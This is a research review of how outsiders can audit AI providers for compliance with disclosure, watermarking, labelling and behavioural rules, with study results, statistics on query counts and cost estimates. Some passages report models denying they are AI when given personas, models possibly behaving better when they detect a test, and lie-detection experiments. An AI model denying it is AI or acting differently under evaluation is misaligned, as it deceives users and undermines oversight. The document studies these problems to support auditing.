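In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI models identify themselves when a user asks directly. They wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and 35 sets of instructions for the model. They ran every combination ten times on each of six text models, for 7,000 tests per model. Two of the six, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, also accept speech, so the researchers put the same questions to both in six synthetic voices.

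Given an ordinary instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", most text models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, although EVI did so much less often. Giving the models a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to under 50% for most of them. Telling them to stay in character lowered it further. When told never to say they were AI, all the text models disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of tests. Longer persona descriptions also tended to reduce disclosure.

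When the prompt told the model never to mention AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero, even if the prompt also told the model always to disclose that it was an AI when asked. GPT-4o disclosed more often when users asked in speech than in text.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the answers into clear disclosures, ambiguous replies and claims to be human, and counted the last two as failures. The rates therefore don't measure lying alone, since a persona that dodged the question with a joke counted the same as one that insisted it was "just a regular guy". The sorting seems reliable, as it matched human judgement on 198 of 200 answers. But every test was a single question in English, and the exact rates may be out of date because newer models have replaced several of those tested.

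A model that denies being AI doesn't necessarily put anyone in breach of Article 50. The duty concerns the finished system, and the provider can inform people with a notice on the screen. Character.AI, for example, displays "This is A.I." in its chat window. If one of its characters then claims to be human, the user has already received the required information. This arguably still breaches the Act, because the information has to be clear and a flat denial could convince someone that the notice is wrong. No court or regulator seems to have decided the question.

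The argument for a breach is much stronger where there is no interface to carry a notice. If an AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table and denies being AI, the restaurant may have had no other notice. The Commission's guidelines also require providers to design AI agents to disclose that they are AI, and whom they act for, when they are likely to deal with a human.

Gausen and her co-authors wrote the models' instructions themselves, so they measured how the models would behave in a product that a company built on them. To test compliance, researchers would have to use the finished product, record any notice that appears and only then ask the question. If a customer-service bot showed no notice and denied being an AI, that would be good evidence of a breach, unless it was obvious that the customer was talking to a machine.

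### Fifty image generators before the duty began

The most useful baseline for marking is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), in which Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig of Maastricht University tested 50 image generators. Article 50 did not yet require any provider to mark its output, so they were measuring existing practice rather than compliance.

They looked for popular systems. By searching Google for "AI image generation", they found ten companies that offered free tools based on their own models. They took another 30 systems from the top results on Google and in Apple's App Store. The last ten were from Hugging Face: the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the page, and five trending applications.

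The researchers generated at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deep fake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the deep fake, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht.

They then read each system's documentation and any available code, and extracted the metadata from the images. They ran a checking tool for C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of where a file came from. They could find detectors for only two invisible watermarks, Google's and one from an open-source library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use, and they ran those too. Finally, they checked the images for visible labels.

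Running the detectors on every image revealed watermarks in six systems whose providers had not disclosed them, which a review of documentation alone would have missed.

The team sorted the systems by how they reached users, because this affects who is responsible for the marks. The table gives the counts from the study's list of results.

| Type of system | Systems | Mark detected or documented | Mark in only some images | Visible label on every image | Visible label optional or only in free version |
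|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app, such as ChatGPT | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| App built on another company's model | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model or application on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| App that doesn't name its model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **All** | **50** | **14** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

The published headline figures, 38% of systems with adequate marking and 8% with adequate deep-fake labels, are based on different standards. The 38% includes the five systems that marked only some of their images, while the 8% excludes the five whose labels users could avoid. A strict count that excludes both groups gives 28% for marking and 8% for labels, and a lenient count that includes both gives 38% and 18%.

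The "adequate" rating is also lenient by the standard of the later code. Six of the 19 systems with marks had only unsigned metadata. Signatories now promise both metadata and an invisible watermark for images. The researchers recorded both only for Gemini, and they did not list its metadata as C2PA.

Marks also didn't reliably pass from a model to the apps built on it. The researchers found no watermark in images from many apps that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. The marking duty belongs to the provider of the finished system, which may be a small company with little technical expertise. At most one in ten of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face had a provider based in the EU.

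The share of AI images with a mark was probably higher than the 38% of systems that added one. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their output, including the makers of some of the most widely used generators.

The 8% is harder to compare with the current law. The researchers treated the company running an app as both provider and deployer, so they expected it to label deep fakes. The Commission's later guidelines describe a deployer as someone who takes responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, which will often be the professional who makes and publishes the picture. On this reading, the companies behind many of the generators without visible labels would not be breaking the law even today.

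### Watermarks that outsiders can't read

The Maastricht researchers could find only watermarks for which they had a detector. Meta, for instance, claimed to use an invisible watermark but had not released a detector for it. A provider that used its own watermark and never mentioned it would have counted as having none. The 31 systems without a known mark may therefore include some that marked every image.

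The duty to provide a means of detection has made it easier for outsiders to check images for watermarks. A provider that claims to use a secret watermark that nobody outside can check has not met the whole duty. Most people still can't check text, because signatories of the code may limit access to their detectors.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested Claude's text for a watermark without using Anthropic's detector. Anthropic says its newer models use a version of SynthID-Text, which uses a secret key and the last few tokens to favour some possible next words over others. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains unusually many of the favoured words. Without the key, a tester has to look for unexplained patterns in a model's word choices.

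Desyatirikov's test gave the model a sentence ending in a number and asked it to complete the sentence with one of four fruits. A watermark should make some fruits more likely after certain digits, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Ten early versions of the test found no such pattern in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on an open model suggested one possible reason. If the watermarking software treats the text of the prompt as already seen, it can switch off the mark where the test checks for it.

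A redesigned test did find a pattern: changing the final digit of a 40-digit number shifted how often Fable chose its most common fruit by up to 57 percentage points. The shift was 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than for others. Desyatirikov had decided beforehand that such uneven refusals would make the result inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of 59 points, so a large shift alone is weak evidence of a watermark.

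The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed both comparison models as marked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points, its pattern resembled Fable's, and it refused none of the prompts. A built-in bias toward particular fruits can't easily explain why the pattern appeared between September and November. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. A watermark is the most plausible cause of the change in Sonnet 5, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a given text carries one.

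Comparisons like this will be harder to repeat. In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, leaving no unmarked model for comparison. Anthropic says six older models may not reliably watermark their text if a developer changes certain settings.

Access to a detector would help, though researchers would still depend on the company's own tool. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Article 50 requires neither an independent audit of the marks nor a detector outside the vendor's control. Researchers could partly address this by testing the detector on a mix of Claude's output, human writing and text from other models, without telling Anthropic which is which. If the detector consistently picked out Claude's text, it would have to be detecting a real difference, though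 not necessarily a watermark.

### What providers have done since August

Older systems had until 2 December to start marking their output, so testers no longer have to find out a system's age before judging it. The duties to tell people about AI and to disclose deep fakes applied to older systems from the start, according to *Watermarking* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the marking rule as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies.

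Nobody seems to have repeated the 50-system test since the duty began, and the December deadline is too recent for a study to cover. Most evidence about current practice therefore comes from the companies.

In the Maastricht study, ChatGPT's images had only C2PA marks. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI now attaches signed C2PA metadata and also embeds Google's SynthID watermark in the pixels. This looks like an improvement, and outsiders can check it with OpenAI's public tool for identifying its images.

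OpenAI moved more slowly on text. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. Developers who use its models through the programming interface could opt in immediately. A developer that builds its own writing app and doesn't opt in could be breaking the law even if OpenAI is not, because the duty falls on whoever provides the finished system.

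The detector catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) when OpenAI sets it to wrongly flag at most 1% of unmarked text. It would therefore miss about one marked passage in five, so a tester would need many passages to judge a system. The code exempts shorter texts, and Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting, said that watermarking harms the quality of only very short ones (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

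By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the code's section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the marking section. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI had not, although the Maastricht team had credited all four with marking images in 2025, before the law required it. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who marks images. Companies that haven't made the code's extra promises still have to obey Article 50.

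### Whether the marks become labels

Social media users can't see machine-readable marks, so someone has to turn them into visible labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identified nine platforms that say they check for these marks, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

To test whether AI-generated posts are labelled, researchers can count labels on public posts or post files of their own. Public posts show what users encounter, but if one has no label, the fault could lie with the generator, the person who posted it or the platform. Researchers who post their own files can first confirm that each file contains a mark. If no label then appears, the platform either failed to detect the mark or chose not to act on it.

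In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for terms related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and experts examined 500 of them closely. They also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools. The table shows their results alongside those of two earlier audits they describe, one by the research group AI Forensics and one by the publication Indicator.

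| Audit | What the researchers checked | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI content in top search results | About half on TikTok; under a quarter on Instagram |
| Indicator, 2026 | Their own uploads from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | About 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Their own uploads that carried standard marks | 61% across four platforms |
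| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Deep fakes that experts identified in public posts | 33% had a label applied by the platform |

Labelling seems to have become more common. In the 2025 audits, creators had added most of the labels themselves. In January 2026, a UK parliamentary briefing reported that X had no specific measures for labelling AI content apart from notes written by its users. By the later audit, all four platforms were applying labels automatically.

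The percentages are weaker evidence of a trend. Indicator tested fewer AI tools and a different set of platforms, so the 61% doesn't show how much any one platform has improved. The AI Forensics figures also count hashtags in creators' captions, while the 33% covers only labels that platforms applied. Some of the remaining two-thirds may have carried a disclosure from their creators.

The 33% could also be too high or too low because the experts could count only the deep fakes they recognised, and they may have missed the most convincing ones. Even so, the deep fakes they found had a median of 160,000 views, so large audiences were seeing realistic fakes without a label from the platform.

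The 61% figure is the clearer finding about the platforms, because a readable mark was present in every case. Platforms also commonly strip the marks after upload, so researchers testing a generator have to check the original file.

Neither figure is a compliance rate. The platforms fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society. The Act lists prominent labels on deep fakes as one possible measure but doesn't make them compulsory, while the Commission's guidance on elections recommends them. A platform that labelled few deep fakes would need to show that it was controlling the risk in other ways, but a single missing label doesn't prove a violation. It also doesn't prove that the person who posted the content broke the AI Act, since many users post in a personal capacity.

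These audits also reward platforms that label too much. A platform that put an AI label on every post would score 100%. To detect this, researchers could upload ordinary photographs alongside the AI images and count how many of the photographs receive an AI label. Mistaken labels can be hard to correct. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal an AI label wrongly applied to their own work.

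## How much can be established by querying a system from outside?

Querying a system can prove that it broke a rule at least once, and can put an upper limit on how often it does so. That limit applies only to queries like those the researchers sent and to the version they tested. Sending thousands of queries is easy, but it is harder to choose the queries, judge the answers and find out which system gave them.

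### From a written rule to a test

Researchers first have to work out what a rule requires. For example, under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, a refusal should typically be one sentence long and never preachy. To test this, researchers write requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for a phishing message from a fake recruiter. They decide in advance that a brief apology passes and a lecture on ethics fails. They also need a rule for exceptions, because the Model Spec allows longer refusals in risky situations. They send each request several times because the answers can vary. People or a language model then label the answers.

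Many legal duties are excluded from testing at the start because no single answer can fulfil or break them. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Anthropic's equivalent (Claude's Constitution), financial conduct rules and Article 50 of the AI Act. Three language models voted on whether an AI system could comply with or violate each obligation in one response, and 489 obligations received a majority of yes votes. The paper withheld 88 of these because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Of the remaining 401, 397 reached the final test.

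The voting models accepted 68% of the rules from company specifications but only 32% of those from AI transparency laws. The researchers had predicted an acceptance rate of at least 60% for Article 50, but the rate was 39%, mainly because the article requires providers to design their systems in a certain way. Only 19 of the 397 tested rules came from transparency laws, so the study mostly measures whether models follow companies' public commitments.

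### Results from BMMS and SpecEval

Rhodes and Singer generated four prompts for each rule: a plain request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. They sent each prompt once to each model, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the answers. The table shows how each of three models did on the strictest rules in its own developer's document, those with words such as "must".

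| Model | Document | Prompts that led to a violation | Rules broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model Spec | 58 of 160 (36.2%) | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's Constitution | 3 of 87 (3.4%) | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude's Constitution | 0 of 88 | 0% |

The 70.7% figure highlighted in the paper's abstract is easy to misread as the share of bad answers. It also depends on the number of prompts, since a fifth prompt per rule could have raised it but not lowered it.

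The comparison between developers is not entirely fair. Models from Google and Meta, which wrote neither document, scored 8 to 12 points higher on Claude's Constitution than on the Model Spec, so the constitution seems easier to follow. The two Claude models violated the Model Spec's strictest rules on about 19% of prompts, which is a better comparison for GPT-4o's 36%. The tested version of GPT-4o was also sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec used in the test, so OpenAI can't have trained it on that text. But age doesn't explain all the violations, because GPT-5.5, which came out after that edition, still had a violation rate of 31.7%, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o on the same plain and adversarial prompts.

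The measured violation rate also depends on which model judges the answers. Three judges scored the same 40 GPT-4o answers, and the violation rate was 35.0% with Claude as judge, 22.5% with a Google model and 42.5% with an OpenAI model. The judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. Rhodes and Singer also found that their extraction sometimes dropped a rule's exceptions, so a model that correctly used an exception would be counted as violating the rule.

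SpecEval, the study in which judges penalised chatbots for explaining CPR, used more prompts per rule, with 20 for each of 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers. Their main measure used a developer's own model to judge its answers against the developer's own document, because a developer can hardly dismiss its own model's judgement. On this measure, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

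These scores reflect differences in documents and judges as well as in models. Google's document came from a 2022 paper on a research chatbot called Sparrow, so Gemini's low score is weak evidence that Google broke a current promise. The percentages also don't estimate everyday behaviour, because GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts and the researchers chose a set that had produced an even spread of good and bad answers.

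Three people also labelled 60 of the answers, but their agreement was little better than chance, with pairwise Cohen's kappa between −0.02 and 0.23. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the large share of compliant answers, which does lower kappa. Some statements, such as one asking for rational optimism, may also be too vague to apply consistently. Most of the models in both studies are now out of date, so the methods are of more lasting interest than the scores.

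### How many queries are enough

If a system fails on a share *p* of queries, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent queries is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system fails on 1% of queries, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 queries is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who gets 300 clean answers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives roughly the same limit.

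| Clean queries | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 53% |
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.3% |

BMMS used four prompts per rule and SpecEval 20, so neither could show that a model reliably followed any particular rule. They were better suited to finding frequent failures and estimating averages. Even an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate may not be reassuring, since a system that has a million conversations a day could still fail in 10,000 of them.

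The calculation also assumes that the queries are independent, which variants of one prompt are not. Suppose the 300 queries are 30 questions, each in ten wordings. A system that handles one wording well will probably handle the other nine. Survey researchers measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

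Here *m* is the number of variants per question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 queries are equivalent to about 55 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. The 5% figure is rough because a tester who has seen no failures can't estimate *ρ* from the results and has to assume a value or take one from a similar test.

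The GPT-4o results show some of this clustering. If the four prompts for each rule had been independent, a violation rate of 36% would have meant at least one violation for about 83% of rules, but the actual figure was 71%. The effect can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a maths test of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages. The true standard error was 1.88 times what the usual formula gave, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

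Repeating a prompt many times can reveal failures that a few attempts miss. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 5,694 safety prompts. The share of unsafe answers was 7.5% whether the model received each prompt 5 times or 150 times, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled with more repeats, from 771 to 1,554. Five repeats were enough to estimate the average, but not to establish that a particular prompt was safe. Testers with a small budget can concentrate on prompts that resemble known failures. Selecting a tenth of the apparently safe prompts in roughly this way uncovered a quarter of the hidden failures.

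### When the judge makes mistakes

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, a system that never fails will still get about six flags in 300 queries. A person should therefore read every flagged answer, which takes little time if there are few. Missed failures have less effect on the upper limit on the failure rate. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, 300 clean results put the limit at 1.25% instead of 1%.

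When there are too many answers to read, researchers can correct the overall rate with the formula used earlier for model cards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A system that got everything wrong would still appear to be 30% accurate. In this example, narrowing the uncertainty in the corrected rate to less than 10 percentage points would take about 200 answers that people had also labelled.

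A correction worked out on one system may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of using the same labelled sample to compare several models. BMMS faces this risk because its judges agreed on about 84% of the Claude models' answers but only 64% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Researchers comparing developers should have people label a sample of answers from each.

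### What access to the model would add

Some questions remain hard however many queries a tester sends. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much difference access makes. They trained neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, varying together how much of the audited model the auditing network could see, how many queries it could send, and the auditing network's size, a proxy for computing power.

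At the lowest level of access, the network had only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the model's internal layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers report AUROC for two of the tasks, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

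| Task | Models audited | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger auditing network | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger networks | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect whether a reported answer was really the model's answer to that query | 1,500 small classifiers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Little beyond the smallest networks | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
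| Detect lies | Four language models | AUROC rose by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | AUROC rose by at most 0.035 with the most data | First internal layer added 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each |

Data and computing power mattered most for measuring the fairness gap, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which outsiders can see. Access was decisive for detecting manipulated answers. A network given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had.

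In lie detection, more data could partly replace access. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, the average AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Using 3,000 transcripts and one layer gave 0.98. But the detectors were trained on models told to lie. On other kinds of lie, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with the most data and full access, so the high scores don't show that anyone can reliably detect lies in a deployed chatbot.

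The two classifier experiments support only limited conclusions about deployed systems. The classifiers had five inputs and learned from artificial data. The auditing networks learned from more than a thousand similar models for which the researchers knew the right answer, and no outsider has a comparable collection of real hiring tools. The effect sizes therefore probably won't carry over to deployed systems.

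The reasoning behind the fairness result should apply to systems of any size, because a tester can measure a gap in outputs from the outputs alone. The tester doesn't need a neural network to do this. Measuring a gap in yes-or-no decisions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 770 independent queries per group. Outsiders usually can't test compliance with New York's hiring law this way, because they can't send queries to an employer's tool.

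The manipulation result is harder to generalise. A chatbot's reply contains much more information than a yes-or-no answer. In the lie-detection task, the reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Goyal and colleagues caution that their three tasks don't represent all audits. Their study is a good argument for deciding access task by task, but it doesn't show how much access a regulator should demand for a particular chatbot.

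### Testing the product that people use

Most of these studies query an API because it is easy to automate, but many obligations apply to the finished product, which can behave very differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. Using the API to test compliance with a duty to make such referrals would therefore have badly underestimated how often the product made them. There is no simple correction for this, because with ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and the API version behaved better overall.

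Other differences are smaller but also systematic. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, ChatGPT relied mostly on editorial and review sites in its consumer interface but shifted towards manufacturers and brands in the API. The account used also matters. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes earlier work in which real users' personalised ChatGPT and Gemini sessions produced different answers from the API. Results can also depend on location. OpenAI announced its text watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU, so a tester in California could find unmarked text even if there was no breach. Researchers should test the consumer product from the country where the rule applies, with both new and long-used accounts.

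Results can also go out of date without warning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses developers send queries to) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details.

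Some changes to a system are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites errors at Anthropic in 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A test run during that period could have found failures that later tests would not reproduce. Testers should therefore record the date and model version of each query and spread the queries over several days.

Models may also behave better than usual when they detect a test. Goyal and colleagues mention this problem but did not study it. Realistic prompts probably reduce the risk. Companies could also deliberately give auditors better answers than ordinary users get, so a finding of compliance is more convincing if the company didn't know who was testing.

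### Which model is answering

A test result is useful as evidence about a named model only if that model produced the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical check for companies that host models with published weights. The tester sends about 25 prompts, ten times each, to the company's API and to a trusted copy of the model. A program then measures how similar the answers are, position by position, and calculates:

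distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If the same model produced both sets of answers, the distance between them should be close to zero. To see whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the program shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

In simulations, the test detected changes such as compression or an added watermark with a median probability of 77%. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per endpoint. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, chance would explain only one or two of those flags. The test can show that an endpoint's answers differ, but it can't identify the cause. The host may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or made a software error.

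Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same test had less than a 20% chance of detecting compressed versions of smaller models. Honest providers can also fail. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs even though its weights and settings stayed the same. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's hidden instructions can cause text-based tests to indicate wrongly that it substituted another model. Its alternative, which compares the software tools a model uses, detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. Before accusing a provider, a tester also needs to know how often the method wrongly flags honest ones.

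Unofficial resellers are a greater risk, and researchers in countries without official access sometimes rely on them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 (46%) failed an identity check based on the model's characteristic answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and don't infer that the seller meant to deceive.

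Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. They can compare a reseller's answers with the official API's, or the official API's answers with its earlier ones, but they can't check that the official API serves the model described in the developer's safety report. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced change, people may no longer be using the model described in the compliance documents.

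## What does each method cost, and which obligations does it suit?

Sending a company a legal request takes about a minute, but collecting the answers can take months. Scoring one training-data summary in full probably takes most of a working day. Researchers can check many obligations in more than one way, but the quickest method may measure something other than what they set out to measure.

### What each method can show

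In this table, a false alarm is a result that wrongly suggests a breach, and a miss is a breach that the method overlooks.

| Method | Suits | Can show | Can't show | Main source of false alarms | Main source of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand search | Duties to publish, for up to a few hundred organisations | Whether an ordinary visitor could find the document | Whether the duty applied | Documents in unexpected places | Similar documents mistaken for the required one |
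| Crawler | Duties to publish, for many organisations or over time | When a document appears, changes or disappears | Whether the document is any good | Forms, logins, odd titles and other languages | Keyword matches that nobody reads |
| Completeness review | Duties with a list of required items | Which items are missing | Whether the rest is true | Optional items scored as compulsory | Vague or false answers that earn the point |
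| Correspondence study | Duties to answer | Silence, delay and refusal | Whether an answer is true | Requests that never reached the right person | Standard replies counted as adequate |
| Mystery-shopper study | Duties to notify | What one kind of user saw | What other users saw | Notices that the tester didn't trigger or that failed to load | Too few visits |
| API probing | Duties about a system's behaviour | That a breach happened, and an upper limit on how often | How the finished product behaves | Errors by the model that judges the answers | Too few queries, or queries too much alike |

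A team that plans to name companies should worry most about false alarms, and some are easier to rule out than others. Anyone can check in a minute that a summary doesn't name the provider's crawler, but confirming that a document is nowhere on a company's website takes much longer, and the answer is never quite certain.

### What published effort implies about cost

Studies usually report effort in hours, questions or queries rather than money. The estimates in the next table assume that labour costs $30 an hour, including overheads, and a query costs one cent.

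| Method | Reported effort | Estimated labour and money | Time to a result | Repeatability | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand search | 155 students, an hour's training each, four employers each, at most 30 minutes per employer | Up to 1.2 hours, or $36, per employer | Weeks | Fair, with the same list and time limit | Low |
| Crawler | About three weeks to download the Hugging Face records | 80 hours to build, then about $7.50 per organisation per round | Days to weeks | High until websites change | Terms of service; data protection |
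| Completeness review | Up to 242 questions per summary, one scorer and one checker | 6 hours, or $180, per document | Weeks | Fair, if the coding rules are public | Low, unless the team wrongly accuses a company |
| Correspondence study | 79 seconds to send each request | 15 minutes, or $7.50, per organisation | Two to seven months | Fair, but companies may recognise the sender | Deception; personal data in replies |
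| Mystery-shopper study | None published for chatbot reminders | 3.5 hours, or $105, per account | Weeks | Low, because products change | False details that break the terms |
| API probing | About 250 queries and under $1 to check which model an endpoint serves | 300 queries and half an hour of reading, or $18, per system | Days | High for a fixed version | Account suspension |

The hand search took 155 hours of training and up to 310 hours of searching for 391 employers, or up to about 1.2 hours per employer, not counting the time the researchers spent checking what the students found. The students received course credit, so the cash cost was much lower than $36 per employer. *Null Compliance* reports that students often used the full half hour and found nothing, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit.

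Van Kempen and colleagues spent just under ten hours sending 454 requests to data brokers. The estimate of 15 minutes per broker also includes assumed time for follow-up questions and reading replies. They collected data for about seven months, but half of the brokers that answered did so within six days, and none asked for the extension the law allows. A team that sent every request within two weeks could therefore have finished the study after about two months. Automating the work would be difficult because 53% of the online forms had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software.

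Blankvoort and colleagues don't report how long a review took. The estimate of six hours per review is based on one minute per question for the scorer, then an hour in which both people go through the scores together. At that rate, reviewing the 80 summaries listed in December would take 480 hours and cost $14,400. The real figures could be lower, since many questions don't apply to every model, or higher for documents that don't follow the official template.

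The estimate for mystery shopping is based on three and a half hours per account: three hours of conversation to test for California's three-hour reminder for minors, and half an hour to open the account and save the evidence. Testing two accounts on each of 50 chatbots would take 350 hours and cost $10,500, although one person could probably run several conversations at once.

Queries are cheap enough that money rarely limits API probing. Goyal and colleagues' largest lie-detection experiment used 3,000 transcripts per model. Making 3,000 queries would cost $30, and paying a person to read every answer at 30 seconds each would add $750.

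### A budget for 200 organisations

Suppose a team wants to check whether 200 organisations have posted a required document. It searches once by hand, then repeats the check every quarter with a crawler. The 30-minute limit and the 79 seconds per message come from the studies above, and the other quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of organisations and coding rules | Assumed | 40 | $1,200 |
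| Training | Four people, one hour each | 4 | $120 |
| Search by hand | Two people per organisation, 30 minutes each | 200 | $6,000 |
| Checking possible documents | 100 documents, 12 minutes each | 20 | $600 |
| Asking organisations to correct errors | 200 messages at 79 seconds; 15 replies at 30 minutes | 12 | $360 |
| **First round** | | **276** | **$8,280** |
| Building the crawler (once) | Programmer at $75 an hour | 80 | $6,000 |
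| Crawler upkeep | 10 programmer hours, plus $100 for servers | 10 | $850 |
| Reading new or changed pages | 40 pages, 10 minutes each | 7 | $200 |
| Hand search of a random sample | 30 sites where the crawler found nothing, 30 minutes each | 15 | $450 |
| **Each quarterly round** | | **32** | **$1,500** |

The first round, the crawler and four quarterly rounds would cost $20,280, not counting supervision, legal advice or writing up. Repeating the search by hand each quarter instead would bring the total to $36,120. The crawler would pay for itself in the second quarterly round, or in the third if the team used only one searcher per organisation for the repeats.

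The sample of 30 sites is meant to catch documents the crawler can't find, but it is small. If the crawler finds nothing on 180 sites and people find nothing on the 30 of those they check, as many as 15 of the 180 could still have the document (with 95% confidence). That is a serious gap if the crawler found only 20. If the team checked a different 30 sites each quarter and still found nothing, this maximum would fall to two by the end of the year. This assumes that the websites don't change and that people never overlook a document, although the New York study shows that they sometimes do.

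### Terms of service and computer-access law

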